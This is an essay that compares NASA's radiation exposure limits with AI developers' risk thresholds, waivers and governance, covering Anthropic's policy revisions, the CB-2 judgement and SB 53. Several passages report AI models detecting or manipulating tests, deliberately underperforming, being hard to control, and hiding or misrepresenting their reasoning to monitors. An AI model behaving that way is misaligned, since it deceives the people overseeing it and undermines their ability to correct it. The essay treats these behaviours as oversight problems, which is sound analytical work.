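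Even the most detailed work on the subject has not completed the conversion from a tolerated level of risk to a measurable limit. Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer add safeguards as soon as its model completes the 32-step network attack even once in a fixed number of trials with a fixed amount of computing. They justify this threshold by the jump from no completions to some, and say they would keep it even if their estimates of harm changed. The threshold is sensible and outsiders could check it, but they did not derive it from a tolerated level of risk.

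A capability is also a worse proxy for risk than a dose. Doses add up, and NASA assumes that doubling the dose doubles the risk. Test scores have no such relationship with harm. A model that goes from solving 60 percent of tasks to 70 percent may be no more dangerous, or it may have gained the one skill that attackers lacked.

A radiation dose has already reached the astronaut's body when an instrument records it, but an AI capability causes harm only if somebody can use it. The same model can therefore be within the risk limit when released to 50 vetted laboratories and far above it when released to the public. Anyone who converts a risk threshold into a capability threshold has to state the conditions of release.

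AI models may also be able to recognise a test and behave differently during it, whereas radiation does not change when a dosimeter measures it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main safety framework, declines to give guarantees about a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". A low score may then mean either that the model lacks an ability or that it deliberately underperformed.

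Finally, the tests often include only a few attempts. If a model fails the network attack in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A developer would need about 370 failures in a row to show that the rate was below 1 percent.

### How a proxy drifts from the risk

Once an organisation has converted a risk into something it can measure, people tend to watch the measurement and forget the risk. The measurement can then stop reflecting the risk accurately. For example, Cucinotta and colleagues objected to the 600 mSv limit because later models may put the risk at that dose well above 3 percent.

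If new research raised the estimated risk for a 35-year-old woman from 5 to 7.5 percent per sievert, her risk at 600 mSv would be 4.5 percent. To keep the risk at 3 percent, NASA would have to lower the limit to 400 mSv. Until it did, an astronaut with a recorded dose of 590 mSv would still comply with the standard, and her dosimeter reading would not reflect the 50 percent increase in her estimated risk.

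Revisions of this size have happened before. In 1989, the NCRP estimated that a dose of 1 Sv gave a young woman a 3 percent risk, but at the rate NASA was using by 2014, the same dose gave a risk of about 6.8 percent. If NASA had fixed its limit at the 1989 dose, a standard meant to allow a 3 percent risk would have allowed more than twice that by the later estimate.

The old rule avoided this because the permitted dose changed whenever the estimates did, but that made careers harder to plan. An organisation can get most of both benefits by publishing a fixed proxy with the risk it represents and committing to recalculate the proxy on a set date.

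An AI developer would have to recalculate far more often. A threshold based on the Cybench test, for example, would have lasted less than a year. When Murray and colleagues ran their simulations in October 2025, the best model they considered solved 55 percent of Cybench, and they treated a model that could solve all of it as a future case. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had excluded Cybench as a risk indicator because models were solving about 93 percent of it.

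The danger from a model can also change after its release. In the 32-step network attack, performance improved by up to 59 percent when the computing budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes), with no sign of levelling off. A model that stays below a capability threshold in testing might therefore cross it later, when cheaper computing lets an attacker afford a longer run. The danger can also fall if defenders use AI to fix the flaws that attackers were exploiting. A capability threshold should state the computing budget and the date of the risk estimate behind it, and it should lapse if the developer doesn't renew that estimate.

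### What developers' frameworks state

The leading developers' published thresholds mostly describe capabilities. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 lists four: helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones, carrying out sabotage in settings where people rely heavily on AI, and automating research. Under the policy, developers should have a strong argument for each that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely or, for sabotage, that the AI will not carry it out. The policy doesn't give a probability that would count as significant.

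Anthropic says AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It acknowledges that the drawback of this flexibility is that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment looks like.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, both quoted by Anterola and colleagues, leave similar room for judgement. OpenAI's "High" level for biology covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's thresholds for biological and cyber misuse refer to help that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". That wording comes closest to a risk threshold, because expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, but it gives no number for either.

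xAI's framework of August 2025 did contain numbers, but they described the model's behaviour. The company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. Anyone with the same questions could check these limits, which is a real advantage. But a refusal rate says little about risk unless the developer also knows how many dangerous requests people make and what they could do with the answers. If a model answered 1 in 20 such requests at random, a person who tried 20 versions of a question would have a 64 percent chance of getting an answer.

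| Framework | What the threshold describes | Numbers in the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capabilities | A doubled rate of AI progress, for automated research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capabilities | None for biology or cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help that adds severe expected harm | None for biology or cyberattacks |
| xAI, August 2025 | Answers in tests | Under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered; under 1 in 2 lies on MASK |

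None of these thresholds gives a probability of catastrophic harm, and they cover different dangers. Anthropic's policy has had no threshold for cyberattacks since February 2026, although only vetted users can use the version of its strongest model with looser cyber safeguards. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview appeared in the same month, and Mythos Preview had done better on the network attack. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's required none for Mythos Preview on cyber grounds.

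Companies publish overall judgements of risk, but usually in words. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its new risk reports would "quantify risk" across its deployed models. But the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, use terms such as "low", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model and its test results, then raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". The company deserves credit for announcing the increase, though "very low" might mean 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and a reader can't tell whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

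### Claude Mythos 5.2 and novel biological weapons

Anthropic's judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 shows how a capability threshold works in practice. The company had to decide whether the model had crossed CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Under the July policy, a model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need, and so develop and deploy a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic had reworded the threshold in May, after conceding that many models already met the earlier wording if read literally.

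Nobody can test this directly without helping to design a weapon. Anthropic instead gave teams a limited time to work on substitute problems with the model's help, including one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
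- On the bacteriophage problem, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. On a second problem, about rare-earth elements, 14 of 16 said so.
- No team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model still made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as exaggerating how new an idea was.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. The low feasibility scores and poor judgement support that conclusion, because a world-leading specialist is valuable mainly for knowing which ideas will work. The estimate of time saved is evidence against it, since it rose by almost 80 percent from one model to another.

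Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of AI companies' safety documents, agreed with the decision but not with how Anthropic reached it. The company had not said what result would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz describes the process as gathering data and then deciding by feel, and doubts that it would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Each model does a little better than the last and so looks like a small step, until somebody finds a way around the remaining weaknesses.

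The doubt is well founded. It is as if NASA recorded every astronaut's dose without saying what dose would end a career. Before testing its next model, Anthropic could publish the feasibility score that would count as crossing CB-2, along with its estimate of the probability of a catastrophic attack at that score. A fixed score would not guarantee that Anthropic caught a sudden jump, but it would stop the company from changing the threshold after seeing the results. The probability estimate would be rough, but publishing it would let experts dispute it.

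A numerical threshold would not settle every dispute. A model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research by helping to double the rate of AI progress. Mowshowitz objects to the company's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, and cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. The threshold applies to progress in AI capabilities, which may rise more slowly than researchers' output, so METR's factor may not measure the same thing. If it does, the central estimate is just below the threshold and the upper estimate is well above it. Whether the model had crossed the threshold would then depend on which estimate Anthropic had promised to use, and its policy doesn't include such a promise.

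## Deciding who sets the limit and who may exceed it

An organisation that chooses its own risk limit, estimates its own risk and grants its own exceptions can comply with almost any rule. NASA does all three for its astronauts, and AI developers do all three for their models. A developer therefore has to decide who inside the company may accept a risk, who can overrule that person, and what happens when the company wants to exceed its limit.

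### NASA as its own regulator

Most American employers have to obey exposure limits set by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The Institute of Medicine explains that a 1958 law lets NASA write the rules for its own operations, which in effect exempts spaceflight from OSHA's limits. Astronauts therefore have no outside regulator in orbit, although NASA still follows OSHA's rules for its ground staff, including astronauts doing ordinary office work.

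For spaceflight, NASA studies the hazard, writes the standard and enforces it. The Institute of Medicine compares NASA with the military, which also does all three itself.

NASA takes outside advice, but its advisers cannot bind it and do not always agree. The NCRP has urged NASA's managers to run a radiation safety programme with clearly defined goals and to record each astronaut's dose for every mission and for the whole career. The NCRP also favoured keeping the 95 percent confidence level, but the National Academies later endorsed the mean, and NASA followed the looser advice. That may have been the right decision, but no outside body could have blocked it.

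### Why a limit is not a target

NASA's duty to keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) still applies when an astronaut is far below the 600 mSv limit. Suppose a crew would receive 300 mSv on a planned mission, and rearranging the ship's water tanks would cut that to 250 mSv with little effort. Both doses are within the limit, but ALARA requires the planners to move the tanks.

The rule that radiation exposure be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" is difficult to apply because "reasonably" needs a definition. NASA has a practical test for solar storms, which can deliver a large dose in a short time. Engineers keep improving a spacecraft's shielding until the next version of the design would reduce the dose by less than 10 mSv. At 5 percent per sievert, 10 mSv carries a risk of death of about 1 in 2,000 for the 35-year-old woman on whom NASA based its limit. Cosmic rays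 are harder to stop. Beyond a certain thickness, extra shielding adds weight and either barely changes the dose or increases it.

An AI developer could adopt a similar stopping rule and keep adding safeguards until the next one would reduce the estimated risk by less than a stated amount. That amount would have to be much smaller than NASA's. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, a developer that ignored reductions in risk of up to 1 in 2,000 could skip a safeguard that would prevent 500 expected deaths.

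Cucinotta and colleagues describe ALARA as a continuing negotiation between health experts, who want less exposure, and mission directors and engineers, who have schedules and budgets to meet. The limit is the health experts' strongest argument, because a mission that exceeds it cannot fly. Cucinotta and colleagues argue that if managers can waive the limit, the experts lose that argument and ALARA becomes weaker too. A safety team at an AI company would be in the same position if the chief executive could approve any exception.

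### What a mission to Mars does to the limit

A spacecraft that barely met NASA's design requirement for cosmic rays in open space would expose its crew to 1.3 mSv a day. An astronaut would reach 600 mSv in about 460 days, and a round trip to Mars with time on the surface could take 900 days or more.

The National Academies concluded that a Mars mission was likely to exceed the limit by up to 150 percent, which would mean a dose of as much as 1,500 mSv. Unless shielding improves, NASA would need one waiver for the mission and another for each astronaut. Cucinotta and colleagues published estimates of what the crew would face on a 900-day mission when the sun is quiet, counting deaths from both cancer and circulatory disease:

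| Astronaut aged 40 | Mean risk of death | Upper end of the 95 percent range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Woman | 8.8% | 21.0% |
| Man | 6.5% | 13.6% |

Because the risks are this high, Cucinotta and colleagues object strongly to waivers. They call it "fundamentally unethical" for an employer to decide that its own employee may face serious harm. They think only an authority independent of both NASA and the astronaut should grant a waiver, after considering everyone affected, including the astronaut's family and the public. Their model is the institutional review board, which approves medical research on volunteers. However, many of these boards belong to the hospital or university that runs the research, so using a review board does not guarantee independence.

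They also argue that waivers are illegal. They cite an NCRP report which explains that American employers generally cannot defend themselves by saying that an injured worker had accepted the danger, since workers have less bargaining power and need the job. The passage they quote supports their claim less than they suggest, because it is about whether a worker's consent protects an employer from liability. An agency could grant a waiver and still be liable for the harm.

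### The case for waivers

A fixed limit on one danger can make a mission more dangerous overall. NASA's standard gives the example of a nuclear engine that would shorten a one-year journey to Mars by 90 days. The crew would avoid 135 mSv of cosmic rays but receive 150 mSv from the engine, far more than the 20 mSv a year that NASA allows from nuclear equipment on board. Their total dose would rise by 15 mSv, a risk of less than 1 in 1,000 at the usual rate, but they would spend three fewer months losing bone and depending on machinery that might fail. A waiver lets NASA weigh the added radiation against these other risks.

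Waivers can also keep the limit strict for everyone else. If NASA could not make an exception for Mars, it might raise the limit for all astronauts, including those on routine trips to the space station. The US Air Force has a comparable process that allows some pilots to keep flying with medical conditions its standards would otherwise rule out.

The National Academies accepted the need for waivers but wanted NASA to justify each one publicly, using an agreed ethical framework, so that nobody would think the exception was built into the standard. Cucinotta and colleagues reply that NASA's managers already have the authority to change the limit for a particular mission, so they do not need waivers.

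Both sides would make NASA explain itself, so they are closer than they seem. Waivers suit cases that nobody could foresee when writing the rule, such as an astronaut having to stay in orbit after a spacecraft breaks down. A Mars mission is different because NASA has known for years that the whole crew would exceed the limit. When everyone on a mission needs an exception, the limit does not apply to that mission. It would be more honest to set a separate limit for Mars, have an independent body approve it, and keep waivers for emergencies.

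Another option is to wait. A National Research Council committee advised in 1998 that NASA postpone long missions until it could control the radiation hazard. Another wrote in 2008 that NASA should not break its limits to suit the engineering it could afford "at a particular level of funding". An AI developer could likewise refuse any waiver justified only by safeguards taking longer or costing more than planned.

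### Who accepts the risk inside an AI company

An AI company has less justification than NASA for granting itself a waiver, because most of the people it endangers never agreed to the risk. It also has more to gain from a waiver. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to persuade investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous.

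Anthropic has published unusually detailed rules on who decides. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, gives the main role to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees meant to protect the company's public mission, also have roles.

| Decision | Who makes it | Role of the board and the Trust |
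|---|---|---|
| Whether a risk assessment is adequate and a model can go ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company informs both afterwards |
| Going ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Both must approve |
| Changing the policy | The board, on a proposal from the same two people | The board consults the Trust |

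In most cases, the two people who accept the risk are the chief executive and another employee of the company. The board can presumably overrule the chief executive, whom it has the power to dismiss, but the policy does not require the board to vote before an ordinary release. In April 2026, Anthropic strengthened the Trust's position by letting it request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Those reviewers can publish their criticisms but cannot block a release.

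The second row of the table is the closest thing in the policy to a waiver process. It requires more people to approve the riskiest kind of argument, and the company must also publish what it knows about its competitors, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. NASA could usefully copy both requirements. But the extra approval applies only if the comparison with rivals plays "a major role", and the company itself judges whether it does.

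### When a rival releases first

A rival's release can make restraint look pointless. For example, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models after a dispute with the company over safety, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

But a second model can still add risk after a rival has released one. A company that wants an exception because of a rival's release should have to estimate this marginal risk.

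Anthropic's February policy has three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a model that could greatly speed up research, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, provided that it keeps its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
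- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commits a company to a delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. A company is most tempted to cut corners in that situation, which may also be the most likely one. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but that does not commit it to pausing.

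### How Anthropic replaced its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was stricter. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company promised that, regardless of what other companies did, it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

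Version 3.0 replaced it. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

- Its capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower studies did not show that it was high.
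- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. A report from the research organisation RAND called the strongest level of security against theft by foreign states "currently not possible".
- If careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

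Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic has said it cannot keep.

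Anthropic's argument about careless rivals is reasonable, and the company published it instead of quietly ignoring the old rule. The new version also added regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review. But competitors were already racing in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful companies went ahead, had "not yet arisen", which means it removed the promise before it had to decide whether to keep it.

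Anthropic would have done less damage by keeping its promise and allowing a waiver when a named rival was about to release a comparable model without comparable protections. It would then have had to defend each waiver with evidence about a particular model. Instead, it rewrote the rule and gave its reasons once, for all future models.

Smaller revisions can also loosen a policy. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger "ASL-3" protections, Anthropic narrowed the list of people those protections had to stop. The old list left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new one left out all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders whom a state had compromised. The company called this a minor revision and recorded it in its public log. There may have been good security reasons for the change, but a reviewer should look closely at any requirement that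 is loosened just before it takes effect.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Two weeks later the company said that Astra had reached the critical threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly, with the strongest cyber abilities initially limited to trusted testers. That may be a sensible way to release a dangerous model, but an outsider would still want to know whether OpenAI's rules already permitted it or somebody had made an exception.

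### What European and Californian rules require

The law could take some of these decisions away from companies, but neither of the two main sets of rules specifies how much risk is acceptable.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms from the most capable models. For each of these risks, a developer that signs the code has to:

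1. Define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer may add estimates of risk but does not have to.
2. Explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound.
3. Leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including uncertainty about how well its safeguards work.
4. Go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

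This covers much of what NASA's old rule did, including an allowance for uncertainty, but the code doesn't specify a probability or how large the margin must be. The developer chooses the tiers and the margin, then judges whether its own model meets them.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is more specific about the harm. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

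- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, carried out by the model without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. It does not set a level of risk above which a release is forbidden, or say how probable a risk must be to count as "material". One company could take the word to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000.

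A company can, however, change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. If a model is about to violate the framework, changing the framework may therefore be safer for the company than granting an exception. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53. Its best-known policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, uses "catastrophic risk" more broadly, for harms such as threats to human existence, and does not quantify it.

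### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

A company's own staff are often best placed to notice that it is accepting too much risk. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. The models have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and some have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

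The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and stop releasing them to the public. Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to allow more security work.

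The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common these doubts are among thousands of employees. But neither company, in the responses Mills reports, denied that the doubts existed. The doubts are also consistent with what the companies have published, since Anthropic warns in its policy that models may learn to manipulate tests.

Anthropic is right that a limit on releases alone would leave a large gap. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were heavily using a model the company had no plans to release. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A risk threshold should therefore apply as soon as a company starts to train or use a model, just as an astronaut's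 recorded dose starts to rise at launch, not on arrival.

SB 53 partly does this by requiring the largest developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This does not give the state power to approve that use.

### A checklist for an outside reviewer

An auditor, regulator or journalist can judge how seriously a company takes its limit without being able to check its risk estimates. The following checks draw on the problems at NASA and the AI companies:

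1. **Independence.** Find out who can approve an exception, and whether that person's pay or shares depend on the release. Anthropic requires that its outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff. The same test should apply to at least one person with the power to say no.

2. **Advance publication.** Compare the date of the limit with the date of the test results. The company should have published the limit, the certainty it requires and the grounds for an exception before it knew how the model had performed. If it changed any of them shortly before a release, ask whether the model would have passed under the old version.

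3. **Recorded reasons.** For each exception, look for the estimated risk, the amount by which it exceeds the limit, the expected benefit, and the reason why waiting would be worse. The record should include objections from the company's own experts. If staff tell reporters about serious doubts that appear nowhere in the company's risk reports, the record is incomplete.

4. **Expiry dates.** An exception should cover one model for a fixed period, and then lapse unless somebody approves it again. The limit itself also needs a review date. NASA has only a trigger, because its standard says that the agency need not update its cancer model until new data change the dose that corresponds to a 3 percent risk by 30 percent. If that dose fell by slightly less than 30 percent, the mean risk at 600 mSv would be almost 4.3 percent, and NASA would not have to recalculate.

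5. **Notice of every exception.** The company should announce an exception before it takes effect, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Anthropic's February policy says that it will generally report departures from its described safeguards in its next risk report, which could be up to six months later. A company that has made no exceptions should say so at regular intervals, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether it made none or failed to report them.
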